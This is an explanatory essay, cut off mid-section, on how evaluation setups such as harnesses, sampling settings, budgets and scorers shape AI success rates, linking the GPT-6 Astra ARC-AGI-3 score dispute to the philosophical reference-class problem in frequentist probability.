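# Specifying the full experimental setup when reporting AI evaluation results

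## What goes into a measured success rate

In an AI evaluation, researchers give an AI model a set of tasks and score the results. The *model* is the trained network at a stated version, without the software around it. Most evaluations produce a single percentage; for example, a model might solve 60% of a set of programming problems. Developers publish these figures when they release a model, and independent organisations run many of the same tests. Readers use the figures to compare models and to judge whether a model is dangerous.

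A measured success rate depends on both the model and how evaluators test it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recounts that evaluators once mostly asked a model a question and judged its answer. Current models also use tools and keep track of information over many steps, and the software and machines that make this possible affect the score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) independently of the developers, warns that evaluators set up benchmarks and access models in different ways, which makes scores on the same benchmark hard to compare.

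### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The same day ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, published two scores for it on the newest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. Astra scored 62.7% with one piece of surrounding software and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both scores come from the Semi-Private set, which ARC Prize keeps for its own evaluations. *Schema* (2026), a paper on AI agents in unfamiliar environments, counts 55 games in that set.

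The games are small, turn-based puzzles on a 64-by-64 grid. They come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. As *Schema* explains, the score combines the levels completed with the number of actions used, measured against people playing the game for the first time. Later levels weigh more, and a player who needs more actions than the human baseline incurs a quadratic penalty. The published percentage is the mean score across games, not the share of games won. ARC Prize counts only moves that affect the game, so reasoning and tool calls do not count against the score.

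The two results differed in the *harness* (sometimes called a scaffold), the software that builds the model's context (the text the model receives with each request), runs its tool calls, handles errors and ends the run. ARC Prize describes its Standard harness as a minimal interface that is the same for every provider. It carries forward the notes that the model chooses to keep, and the model has to work from those. The Provider Adapter harness uses context-management features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserved the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and applied compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can keep using what it has already worked out.

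The second harness followed a dispute in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Sol could see a record of past moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work the game out again at each turn. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and replaced the truncation with compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI measured the higher score itself and had an obvious interest in it. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

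With Astra, ARC Prize ran both harnesses itself, at six levels of reasoning effort. This setting controls how much a model reasons before it acts. The table gives the scores and costs ARC Prize published, and the last column is the difference between the two scores.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 |
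| xhigh | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 | 61.5 |

The two headline figures differ in reasoning effort as well as in harness. The 62.7% comes from the Standard harness at "max" effort, and the 99.9% comes from the Provider Adapter at "high". The gap between the harnesses is 35.9 points when both run at "max" and 80.5 when both run at "low". Changing the effort level moved scores by up to 45 points under the Standard harness but only about three under the Provider Adapter. At every level, the Provider Adapter scored higher and cost less. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so some of the smaller differences may be chance, including Astra's 1.3-point higher score at "high" than at "max"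 under the Provider Adapter.

ARC Prize's two figures appear not to have changed since. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* gave the same pair weeks later. OpenAI, however, revised its own announcement after the launch. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Fortune magazine compared archived copies of that post and found five changed metrics. The draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave the ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, whereas the published post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 99.9%. Since 98.6% is also the Provider Adapter score at "max", OpenAI may simply have replaced one run's score with another's.

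Many reports then repeated the 99.9% without mentioning its harness and compared it with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the same benchmark with the standard harness. The Next Web, which had printed that comparison itself, later gave 62.7% against 7.8% as the like-for-like pair. Reports also disagreed about the Provider Adapter. Live Science described it as proprietary and closed to rival developers, while The Next Web wrote that it uses documented features open to any developer. The Next Web's account fits better with ARC Prize's open-source testing repository, which documents both harnesses.

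### From prompt to score in a coding task

A coding task shows which other parts of the setup affect a model's success rate. The following example is invented but resembles those in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems. A library's date-parsing function wrongly rejects 29 February in leap years, and the model has to fix it.

In *Messier*, Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026) write the task as a pair, T = (I, s₀), where I is the instruction, here a description of the bug, and s₀ is the starting state of the environment. The *environment* is the machine, files, network and services on which the model acts during the task. For coding tasks it is usually a container, an isolated software system that holds a copy of the library and the programs needed to run it. If one of those programs is missing, even a correct repair by the model may fail.

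The harness first assembles the prompt from a system message with general instructions, the description of the bug, and a list of available tools with the format the model must use to request them. It then sends the prompt to the model, often through a commercial provider's API.

The model produces its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the serving software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The *sampling settings* control this process. Temperature sets how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens, top-p removes the unlikely ones, and other settings limit the reply's length or set the reasoning effort. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can lead to a correct repair on one run and a faulty one on the next.

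If the reply contains a request to run the library's existing tests, the harness has to find the request in the text, execute the command in the environment and capture the output, because the network cannot run anything itself. How the harness reads the reply is also a choice. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness* documents a setup in which a model may name its next move in ordinary prose or in a structured format, and the harness retries when a structured reply is invalid. Another harness might count the same reply as a failure.

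The harness now adds the test output to the context and sends the whole context back to the model. The model requests to open the file that contains the date function, receives its contents, requests an edit and runs the tests again. Each round lengthens the context. Eventually the harness has to keep, shorten or drop the earlier text, and the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses differed in how they did this.

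The loop stops when the model signals that it has finished or when the run reaches its *budget*, the limit on tokens, steps, attempts, time or money. In the example, a ten-step limit might end the run just before the model edits the right line, while a limit of thirty might let it finish. Evaluators also limit whole evaluations, but the stated limit is not always the one applied. ARC Prize's testing policy caps runs at $10,000, but each of the twelve Astra runs in the table cost more.

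The last component is the *scorer*, the test, rule, person or second model that decides whether the attempt succeeded. For the date function, it could be a suite of 12 tests that the model has not seen. Krsteski and colleagues separate the individual checks from the rule that combines them. The checks return results r₁ to r_N, and a scoring rule f turns these into one outcome, S = f(r₁, …, r_N), which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the repaired code passes 11 of the 12 tests, a rule that requires all 12 records a failure, while a rule that requires at least 90% records a success for the same code, because 11/12 is about 92%.

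A *trial* is one pass through all these steps with one configuration on one task. A *configuration* is one model together with one fully specified setup. The *setup* is everything other than the model that can affect the score, including the prompts, sampling settings, route of access to the model, harness, tools, environment, budget and scorer. ARC Prize's table covers one model in twelve configurations, which combine two harnesses with six levels of effort.

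Published reports differ in how they use terms such as "scaffold" and "harness". Krsteski and colleagues treat the model and its scaffold as a single unit, the agent, because the same model can perform very differently under different scaffolds. Epoch AI counts prompt templates and sampling parameters as parts of the scaffold, and OpenAI includes prompts, memory and retries in the harness. Two evaluators who both report using "the same harness" may therefore have held different things constant.

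### The success rate and its standard error

The *success rate* is the share of trials that the scorer counts as successes. With k successes in n trials, it is k/n, so a configuration that succeeds in 120 of 200 trials has a success rate of 60%.

A second batch of 200 trials would probably not produce exactly 120 successes. The usual measure of this chance variation is the standard error. Code each trial as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let p be the probability of success. A single trial then has a variance of p(1 − p). If the trials are independent and share the same p, the number of successes in n trials has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n to obtain a rate divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root:

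SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Evaluators do not know the true success rate p, so they estimate the standard error from the observed rate. For an observed rate of 0.60 over 200 trials, the standard error is √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200) ≈ 0.035, or about 3.5 percentage points. A common rough interval extends two standard errors each way, here from about 53% to 67%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many trials.

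Chance variation can account for differences that look meaningful. Epoch AI ran the open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test with 198 questions, using different prompts and temperatures, and obtained average scores between 74% and 80%. It did not consider the differences statistically significant, and it had seen variation in that range even when the implementation was unchanged. A score of 77% on 198 questions has a standard error of about 3.0 points. The difference between two such independent scores has a standard error of about 4.2 points, so a six-point gap is less than one and a half standard errors.

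The formula makes strong assumptions. Tasks differ in difficulty, and 200 trials may mean 200 tasks attempted once or 20 tasks attempted ten times each, which calls for other calculations. The standard error of 3.5 points also covers only the variation expected from repeating the trials under the same setup. All 200 trials used the same harness, budget and scorer, so they cannot show how a different harness or a larger budget would have changed the rate. Running 20,000 trials would reduce the standard error to about a third of a point, but it still would not measure the effect of changing the harness or budget.

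The gap between Astra's two scores is far larger than this kind of error. An ARC-AGI-3 score is an average of graded results, not a share of successes, but for independent results between 0 and 1 the same formula gives an upper limit on the standard error. For a mean of 62.7% over 55 games, that limit is about 6.5 points. The two harnesses, both run at "max" effort, produced scores 35.9 points apart. An evaluator who had run only the Standard harness could have reported 62.7% with an accurate margin of error and not known that the other harness would give 98.6%. A report that a model solved 60% of its tasks, give or take 3.5 points, may therefore describe the model together with the setup used in those trials, rather than the model alone.

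## The reference-class problem in frequentist statistics

Frequentists interpret a probability as a relative frequency, the share of cases in some class that have a given attribute. This class is the *reference class*. Any person or event belongs to many classes, and an attribute's frequency usually differs between them. The *reference-class problem* is the question of which class, if any, gives the probability for a particular case.

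The English logician John Venn described the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. He observed that every individual has an indefinite number of attributes and therefore belongs to an indefinite number of classes. His example is the probability that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption (tuberculosis), will live to sixty-one.

Suppose 70% of fifty-year-old Englishmen live to sixty-one, but only 30% of those with consumption do. Both figures can be correct because they describe different groups of men. A larger survey would reduce the error in each figure but would not make them equal. Smith, who belongs to both groups, may also be a smoker and the son of long-lived parents, and each attribute puts him in a further class with its own survival rate.

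Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, gave the problem its usual formulation in *The Theory of Probability* (1949). He wrote that to find the probability of an individual future event, we must first place it in a suitable reference class. But the same event fits into many classes, and they yield different probabilities.

### Actual and hypothetical frequencies

Actual frequentism, also called finite frequentism, defines an event's probability as its relative frequency among cases that actually occur. If 700 of the 1,000 men in a class live to sixty-one, the probability of survival in that class is 0.7. This makes probabilities easy to check, but it gives odd results for small classes. If someone tosses a coin once and then melts it down, its probability of heads is either 0 or 1. If they toss it exactly three times before melting it, the probability cannot be one half, even if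 the coin is perfectly symmetrical. A frequentist who wants an intermediate probability for a single toss has to group it with other tosses and decide which ones to include.

Hypothetical frequentism defines probability as the frequency that would emerge if the trials went on forever. If an attribute A occurs n(N) times in the first N trials, its probability is the limit of n(N)/N as N goes to infinity. Hubert (2020) recalls in *Reviving Frequentism* that John Kerrich tossed a coin 10,000 times and got 5,067 heads. An actual frequentist would put the probability of heads in that class of tosses at 0.5067, while a hypothetical frequentist can treat the result as evidence for a limit of 0.5.

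But nobody observes an infinite sequence. The philosopher Alan Hájek, whom Hubert quotes, imagines a coin that lands heads on its only toss. He argues that nothing settles how a second toss would have landed, so there is no fact about what the infinite sequence would look like. The hypothetical version also leaves open which reference class to use. To continue the sequence that begins with John Smith, one has to decide whether the other members are Englishmen, consumptives or both.

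The mathematician Richard von Mises was stricter, allowing probabilities only within a *collective*, an infinite sequence of observations that meets two conditions. The relative frequency of each attribute must approach a limit, and that limit must stay the same in any infinite subsequence chosen by a rule that decides whether to include each trial without using its result. The alternating sequence heads, tails, heads, tails has a limit of one half but fails the second condition, because taking every second toss selects only tails. In a true collective, no such rule for choosing when to bet can change a gambler's frequency of winning. The logician Alonzo Church later restricted the rules to computable ones, because some conceivable rules would happen to select only the winning trials.

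For von Mises, a probability is a property of the collective. An insurer can give a probability of death for a class, such as insured men of forty-one in one country who do not have dangerous jobs, but von Mises held that the phrase "probability of death" has no meaning for a single member of that class. He also considered whether adding more and more of a man's characteristics to the definition of the class would lead to the right value. This narrowing has no natural end until the class contains only that man, and then no collective remains. Von Mises avoids the reference-class problem by rejecting the question about a single man, but insurers and doctors still have to act on some answer to it.

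### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

Reichenbach wanted to keep a use for single-case probabilities. He agreed that a frequency belongs to a class, but he thought a probability statement about one case had a derived meaning, which people transfer from the class to the individual so that they can act. He proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. With the invented figures above, that class is consumptive Englishmen of fifty, which gives Smith a 30% chance.

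Choosing a reference class requires balancing similarity against the amount of data. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate this with Alice, who wants life insurance. If the insurer uses only past customers identical to Alice in every way, the class is empty. If it includes people who differ from her, it gains data but has to decide which differences to ignore.

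Hájek argued in 2007 that Reichenbach's rule often fails to single out a class. One reason is that "reliable" is vague. A frequency from 100 men has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, and one from 10,000 men up to half a point. The rule sets no maximum error, and a stricter standard can lead to a wider class and a different probability.

Classes may also overlap only partly. In Hájek's example, Smith, a consumptive Englishman, visits Madeira. There are reliable statistics on English visitors and on consumptive visitors, but none on visitors who are both. Neither class contains the other, so the rule leaves two rival classes. Venn had already given figures for a case of this kind, supposing that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten consumptives. The advice to Smith then depends on which statistic his doctor applies.

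These two statistics do not determine the missing one. For example, 50 people could belong to both a group of 1,000 English residents, of whom Madeira harms 900, and a group of 1,000 consumptive residents, of whom it helps 900. These totals are consistent with Madeira harming all 50 or helping all 50, so the frequency among consumptive Englishmen can be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Reichenbach recognised that the probability calculus cannot settle such a case, and advised collecting more data on the narrowest common class. That is good advice for an insurer who can wait, but it does not give Smith's doctor a Madeira statistic to use today.

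Sometimes the narrowest common class has only one member. Roth and Tolbert discuss a version of a well-known puzzle in which 1,000 people attend a rodeo and only 10 pay. Ten attendees are former Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former scout. The probability that he failed to pay is 99% relative to the whole crowd, 10% relative to the scouts and 33% relative to the Canadians. However, these counts imply that Alfred paid, because otherwise the nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians would be eleven different people, one more than the number who paid. If 20 people had paid, the counts would not determine whether he did, and the three probabilities would be 98%, 10% and 33%.

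One could define the reference class using only attributes relevant to the outcome, such as Smith's illness but not his surname. Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, replies that it is unclear which evidence is relevant without an appeal to probabilities. Illness is relevant to survival because it changes the probability of survival, so judging relevance already requires the kind of probability that the reference class was supposed to supply.

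The philosopher Wesley Salmon required a reference class to be homogeneous, meaning that no further division of it changes the probability of the outcome. Roth and Tolbert point out that this condition covers every possible division, so nobody can verify it with finite data.

### The metaphysical and epistemological problems

Hájek distinguishes two forms of the reference-class problem. The *metaphysical* problem concerns what the probability is. If Smith's probability of survival is 70% relative to one class and 30% relative to another, there seems to be no single fact about how likely Smith is to survive. The *epistemological* problem concerns what someone should believe or do. An insurer may accept both figures as correct but still has to set one premium.

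He also argues that other interpretations of probability face the same difficulty. The classical interpretation, championed by Pierre-Simon Laplace, divides the number of favourable outcomes by the number of equally possible ones, so the result depends on how one lists the possible outcomes. Two coin tosses have four possible sequences, which makes the probability of two heads 1/4. Counting the possible numbers of heads instead (none, one or two) gives 1/3. Even a single toss can be ambiguous, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), because if the outcomes are the ways a coin could land, its edge should presumably count too.

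Logical interpretations, such as Rudolf Carnap's, treat probability as the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis. The probability that Smith survives then depends on which evidence one includes. Hájek notes that Carnap's requirement to use the total evidence resembles the search for the right reference class. Both raise the question of which facts are relevant.

Subjectivists identify probabilities with a person's degrees of belief. Some require only that these beliefs obey the probability calculus, which permits almost any degree of belief about Smith. Others also require beliefs to match known frequencies, and then have to say which frequencies. In medicine, Jonathan Fuller proposed reading the probabilities doctors give for individual patients as degrees of belief. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that this does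 not solve the real problem of deciding which objective considerations matter.

Some versions of these interpretations do avoid the reference-class problem. Hájek calls them "no-theory" theories because they leave it unclear why probability should guide anyone's reasoning or decisions. For example, a subjectivist who accepts any consistent set of beliefs doesn't need to choose a reference class, but can give the insurer little guidance.

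Hájek's own proposal concerns conditional probability, the probability of A given B. Textbooks usually define it from unconditional probabilities:

P(A | B) = P(A ∩ B) / P(B), provided that P(B) > 0

Here A ∩ B means that A and B both occur. Hájek reverses the order and treats conditional probability as basic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi among others who do the same. One reason is that people often know a conditional probability without having the quantities on the right-hand side. For example, a coin lands heads with probability 1/2 given that someone tosses it fairly, whether or not there is a definite probability that someone will toss it.

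On this proposal, "the probability that Smith survives" is incomplete, just as "Smith is taller" is. The probability of survival is 0.7 for an Englishman of fifty and 0.3 for a consumptive Englishman of fifty. These are different quantities, so they do not conflict, and the metaphysical problem disappears. Hájek concedes that the epistemological problem remains, because the insurer still has to choose among the conditional probabilities. The insurer may not be able to condition on everything known about Smith, since, as the Madeira example shows, there may be no statistics for that combination.

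### From the sequence of trials to the arrangement

In papers published in 1957 and 1959, Popper argued that frequentists should attend to the conditions that produce a sequence of trials as well as to the sequence itself. In his example, someone throws a loaded die many times and gets a six in a quarter of the throws. The sequence also includes a few throws of a fair die. Each fair throw belongs to a sequence in which the frequency of sixes is 1/4, yet the probability of a six on that throw is surely 1/6.

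The fair throws barely affect the overall frequency. With 9,997 throws of the loaded die and three of the fair one, the expected share of sixes is 24.9975%. A frequentist could put the fair throws in a class of their own, but the share of sixes among three throws can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. To get 1/6, the frequentist has to refer to the throws that would follow if someone kept throwing the fair die.

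Popper therefore required every admissible sequence, actual or virtual, to have generating conditions. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, quotes Popper's definition of these as "a set of conditions whose repeated realisation produces the elements of the sequence". Popper concluded that the probability belongs to the conditions, and he called it a *propensity*, a tendency of an experimental arrangement to produce certain frequencies when someone repeats the experiment. A die on its own has no such propensity, because the effect of loading it depends on gravity and on how someone throws it. Someone who places it carefully on the table can get a six every time. An arrangement can have a propensity even if someone uses it only once, so Popper could assign a probability to a single throw.

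Ian Hacking, a Canadian philosopher, developed a related idea in *Logic of Statistical Inference* (1965). His term *chance set-up* refers to a device or part of the world on which one can conduct trials, each with one result from a class of possible results. Examples are a coin with a tossing mechanism and a piece of radium with a detector. Hacking treated the long-run frequency as a dispositional property of the set-up, which it can have even if nobody runs it for long, just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it. The chances also depend on the kind of trial. When a person draws two balls from an urn of coloured balls, the chances on the second draw depend on whether the person puts the first ball back.

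Both accounts exclude classes that group trials together by accident. In Popper's example, the fair throw comes between throws of a loaded die, but its position in the sequence does not affect how it lands. But neither account determines which features define the arrangement. "Throwing this die" and "throwing this die from a height of ten centimetres with the six facing up" may give different frequencies. Hubert considers a machine that replicates the exact conditions of a toss every time. A coin that lands heads once in this machine will always land heads, so its probability of heads is 100%. The usual value of one half requires some variation in how people toss the coin.

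Casino games raise the same difficulty. Höltgen recounts that Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device to predict roulette results and used it successfully in casinos in the 1960s. The standard odds are for a spin described without any measurements of it. Including measurements in the description changes the probabilities, even though the wheel is the same.

Popper's move thus turns the choice of a reference class into a choice of which conditions must stay the same when someone repeats the experiment. Hájek therefore includes versions of the propensity interpretation among those with a reference-class problem. The restatement is still useful where experimenters control the conditions, because they can write them down so that others can reproduce them and check the frequency. It helps less with John Smith, because nobody can repeat the next eleven years of his life. Any repetition has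 to involve other men, and choosing them requires a list of attributes.

Some propensity theorists avoided choosing a reference class by including all the circumstances of an event. David Miller, for example, related the propensity of a single event to the complete state of the universe at the time. This gives each event one value, but such a state does not recur, so nobody can estimate the value directly from repeated trials.

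### Recent replies

Hubert tries to revive frequentism by deriving frequencies from physics. He calls a behaviour *typical* if almost all possible initial states of the universe lead to it under a deterministic theory such as Newtonian mechanics. In his account, an outcome has probability p if the process that produces it can in principle be repeated infinitely, the repetitions are uncorrelated, and the frequency of the outcome typically approaches p.

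According to an inequality that Hubert uses, the frequency of heads in N tosses of a fair coin lies within ε of one half for a share of initial states greater than 1 − 1/(ε²N). With a million tosses and ε = 0.01, this bound is 1 − 1/(0.01² × 1,000,000) = 0.99, so more than 99% of the initial states lead to a frequency between 49% and 51%.

This gives hypothetical frequentism the physical basis that Hájek found missing. The laws and the initial state determine how a second toss would have landed, even if nobody can work it out. The probability still depends on the process described, since the same coin has a different probability in the exact tossing machine than in a human hand. Hubert also accepts that physics will not support every ordinary use of "probability" and leaves the rest to other interpretations.

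Roth and Tolbert consider predictions about many people rather than a single case. Suppose a hospital has two predictors that each estimate a patient's chance of readmission from their records. Both match the observed readmission rates in every class of patients the hospital has checked, but they often disagree about individual patients. The hospital seems to have no statistical reason to prefer either one.

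The patients for whom the first predictor gives a probability at least 10 points lower than the second form a new reference class on which to test both predictors. If the first predicts an average readmission rate of 30% for this group and the second predicts 50%, they cannot both be right about the group. If the observed rate is 45%, the first is off by 15 points and the second by 5. The hospital can correct a predictor that misses by too much, which lowers its average squared error, and then look for the next large disagreement. The process must end because each correction reduces the error by at least a fixed amount and the error cannot fall below zero.

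How much data this takes depends on the level of agreement the hospital wants. Roth and Tolbert consider two predictors with an average squared error of at most 0.1. They estimate that getting them to agree within 5 percentage points on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence that the procedure succeeds, takes on the order of 800 rounds and 34,000 data points. The result applies to the population from which the hospital draws its data. It limits how often two corrected predictors can disagree substantially, but it does not guarantee that they agree about any particular patient. A patient like Alfred may be among the other 5%, and Roth and Tolbert acknowledge that the individual problem remains.

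Höltgen denies that there is a problem. In his view, every probability is the output of a *prediction method*, which selects features of a situation and uses a rule to turn them into a number. For example, the actress Angelina Jolie reported that her doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. They had presumably classified her as a woman with a particular genetic mutation and looked up the frequency for that group. On Höltgen's account, she could regard the figure as her own risk as long as she understood that it depended on this method. He also thinks Hájek's conditional probabilities are still incomplete. Two mortality tables can give different survival rates for consumptive Englishmen of fifty, so the condition alone does not determine the number.

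Höltgen judges predictions by their *calibration*. Predictions are calibrated if their probabilities add up to the number of events that occur. Suppose 100 of 1,000 fifty-year-old Englishmen have consumption, and 700 of the 1,000 live to sixty-one, including 30 of the consumptives. A method that gives every man a 70% chance of surviving predicts 700 survivors, so it is calibrated for the whole group. But it predicts 70 survivors among the consumptives, and only 30 survive. A second method gives the consumptives a 30% chance and the others about 74.4%, and it is calibrated for both subgroups. An insurer who charges all 1,000 men the same premium can use either method, but a doctor who treats consumptives needs the second.

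The choice of a reference class therefore depends on the decisions the predictions are meant to support. This answers the epistemological problem in practice for someone who makes many similar decisions and can check the results, although they still have to choose the groups on which the predictions should be calibrated. The problem is harder for individual decisions with serious consequences. Höltgen says that when a person makes only a few such decisions, for example about breast cancer treatment, it is too much to assume that the predictions will be calibrated on so small a set.

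## Whether a success rate belongs to the model or to the whole setup

An AI evaluation is a chance set-up in Hacking's sense, because evaluators can run the same configuration many times and count the successes. Let s(M, C) be the probability that model M succeeds under setup C on a task drawn from a stated population. The observed success rate estimates this probability.

A report has to state the population of tasks because tasks differ in difficulty. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives each task its own probability of success for a particular agent and grader, and takes the mean over the population as the overall probability. A model that solves half the tasks with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3 has an overall probability of 0.6. A model that solves every task with probability 0.6 has the same overall probability,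 but only the first model's would fall if the population had a larger share of the harder tasks.

A success rate can measure performance on one fixed set of questions or estimate performance across the wider population of similar questions. NIST, the US standards institute, calls the first *benchmark accuracy* and the second *generalized accuracy*. The same 500 answers can be used to estimate either, but the estimate of generalized accuracy is more uncertain.

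### Three ways to get one number per model

People who compare models usually want one number for each model, without a C in it. An evaluator can get one by fixing a single setup C₀ and reporting s(M, C₀) for every model. Another way is to search a set K of setups that fit within a budget and report the best result:

max s(M, C) for C in K

The evaluator can also average over K, giving each setup a weight w(C) so that the weights add up to 1:

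Σ w(C) × s(M, C)

These methods can rank the same models differently. In the invented example below, the values under the three setups are true probabilities, so none of the differences come from chance.

| Model | Setup 1 | Setup 2 | Setup 3 | Maximum | Equal-weight average | Average with weights 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.557 | 0.57 |

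B scores five points higher than A under setup 1, but A scores twelve points higher if an evaluator compares each model's best result across the three setups. B leads again when the setups are weighted equally. But if 20% of the work will run under setup 1, 70% under setup 2 and 10% under setup 3, A's average is 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.62, while B's is 0.57.

A fixed setup takes the fewest resources to run and is the easiest for others to repeat. However, the evaluator's choice of setup can determine the ranking, and someone who sees only the results for setup 1 cannot tell that A would score higher under setup 2.

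The maximum suits questions about what someone could get a model to do, which often matter most for dangerous capabilities. It depends on how widely the evaluator searches. Adding setups to K can raise the true maximum but never lower it, so there may be a better setup than the best one found so far. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that success on a test depends heavily on the chosen examples and on how someone instructs the system, which makes it particularly hard to show that a system lacks a capability.

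Reporting only the best of several measured results also exaggerates the success rate. If a model has a true success probability of 0.60 under each of three setups, and the evaluator runs 200 trials under each, the highest of the three observed rates will be about 0.63 on average, because picking the highest rate favors setups that did well by chance. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, describes the same inflation when evaluators pick out the test items whose scores fell most. His remedy, which also works for setups, is to choose with one half of the trials and estimate with the other.

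An average needs weights, and equal weights make the result depend on how the evaluator lists the setups. If the evaluator lists three slight variants of setup 2 as separate setups, the total becomes five and the equal-weight averages become 0.58 for A and 0.566 for B, so A now leads. The classical interpretation of probability had the same weakness, since its results depended on how the possible outcomes were listed. Weights taken from actual use avoid this problem, but they describe one group of users at one time.

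### The rate as a property of the configuration

On one view, a success rate describes only the configuration that produced it. Freiesleben and Zezulka defend a similar view of benchmarks for predictive machine learning in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). They argue that scores alone measure, at best, performance relative to a particular dataset and learning problem, and that broader scientific conclusions need further assumptions.

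Published tables of results for AI agents often score the whole setup rather than the model alone. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, describe every evaluation as a table with a row for each system and a column for each task. In a test of factual knowledge, a row is usually a single model. In agent benchmarks such as SWE-bench, a row is a model combined with a scaffold, because the scaffold's search strategy, tools and error handling substantially affect the result. They warn that a statistical estimate of a model's ability from such a table partly reflects the scaffold.

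This position requires the fewest assumptions, but an evaluator who takes it still has to decide where the configuration ends. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, point out that the same weights and inputs can give different outputs under different inference engines, the programs that run the network. The evaluator could add the engine, then the hardware, the time of day and the random seed. Eventually the description would fit only one trial, as von Mises found when he kept adding characteristics to the class of insured men. A usable description has to leave some conditions free to vary.

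Evaluators also have to choose what counts as the model. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify a language model with its core function, which takes a list of tokens and returns a score for every token in its vocabulary. They treat everything else as background conditions, including the tokenizer that turns text into tokens, the sampling procedure, the prompts and any content filters. On this definition, a model on its own has no success rate at coding, because it cannot take the text of the task as input without a tokenizer.

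They say this boundary is largely a matter of convention and suggest treating a feature as part of the model to the extent that it stays fixed across all evaluations. Different evaluators could then draw the boundary in different places. A developer can switch a content filter on and off to measure its effect, but an outside evaluator who can reach the model only through the filter can't.

The configuration view is also too narrow for many purposes. Companies choose a model before they have built the software around it, and they want to know how it will do in setups that nobody has tested. If s(M, C) hardly changes over a range of setups, dropping the C within that range does little harm. In the example, a success rate of about 56% for B is accurate to within two points under all three setups. Any single figure for A would be off by at least 20 points under at least one of them.

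### Capability as a disposition of the model

Harding and Sharadin begin by distinguishing competence from performance. In their example, Kevin can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. He makes mistakes in a badly lit room, but he still has the ability. Similarly, a model with the same weights may fail under one prompt and succeed under another. On this view, A's three success rates are three performances by a model with one set of abilities.

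The simplest definition of such an ability is that a model can do something if it does so reliably under at least some background conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most machine-learning practitioners have this definition in mind, but they reject it because a model can succeed by coincidence. If a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the model will give the right answer without doing any addition. Memorised test data cause the same problem in real evaluations. Harding and Sharadin cite work showing that GPT-4 had largely memorised a dataset of causes and effects that researchers used to test causal reasoning.

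They therefore propose a *conditional analysis*. Roughly, a model is able to do X if it would reliably succeed at X whenever it "tried". More exactly, there must be some background conditions under which, reliably across tasks, if the model's output is best explained as directed at doing X, the model succeeds at X. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) repeats the short version in its account of what evaluations should target.

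Harding and Sharadin offer a behavioural test for "trying" that does not require a model to have intentions or a will. The model's output should change when the task changes, and stay the same when only irrelevant details change. A model that is trying to add 23 and 34 should change its answer if 23 becomes 24, but not if "23 + 34" is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". The model told to output 57 fails the test because it still answers 57 when the numbers change. A model that passes the test but gives a wrong answer has tried and failed.

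To apply the analysis, an evaluator runs the model on many tasks under several setups, checks whether the model was trying in each output, and discards the outputs where it wasn't. The model has the ability if, under at least one setup, it reliably succeeds in the remaining outputs.

The discarded outputs can change the interpretation of a score. Let t(M, C) be the share of tasks on which the model tries, and q(M, C) its success rate on those tasks. If it never succeeds without trying, then

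s(M, C) = t(M, C) × q(M, C)

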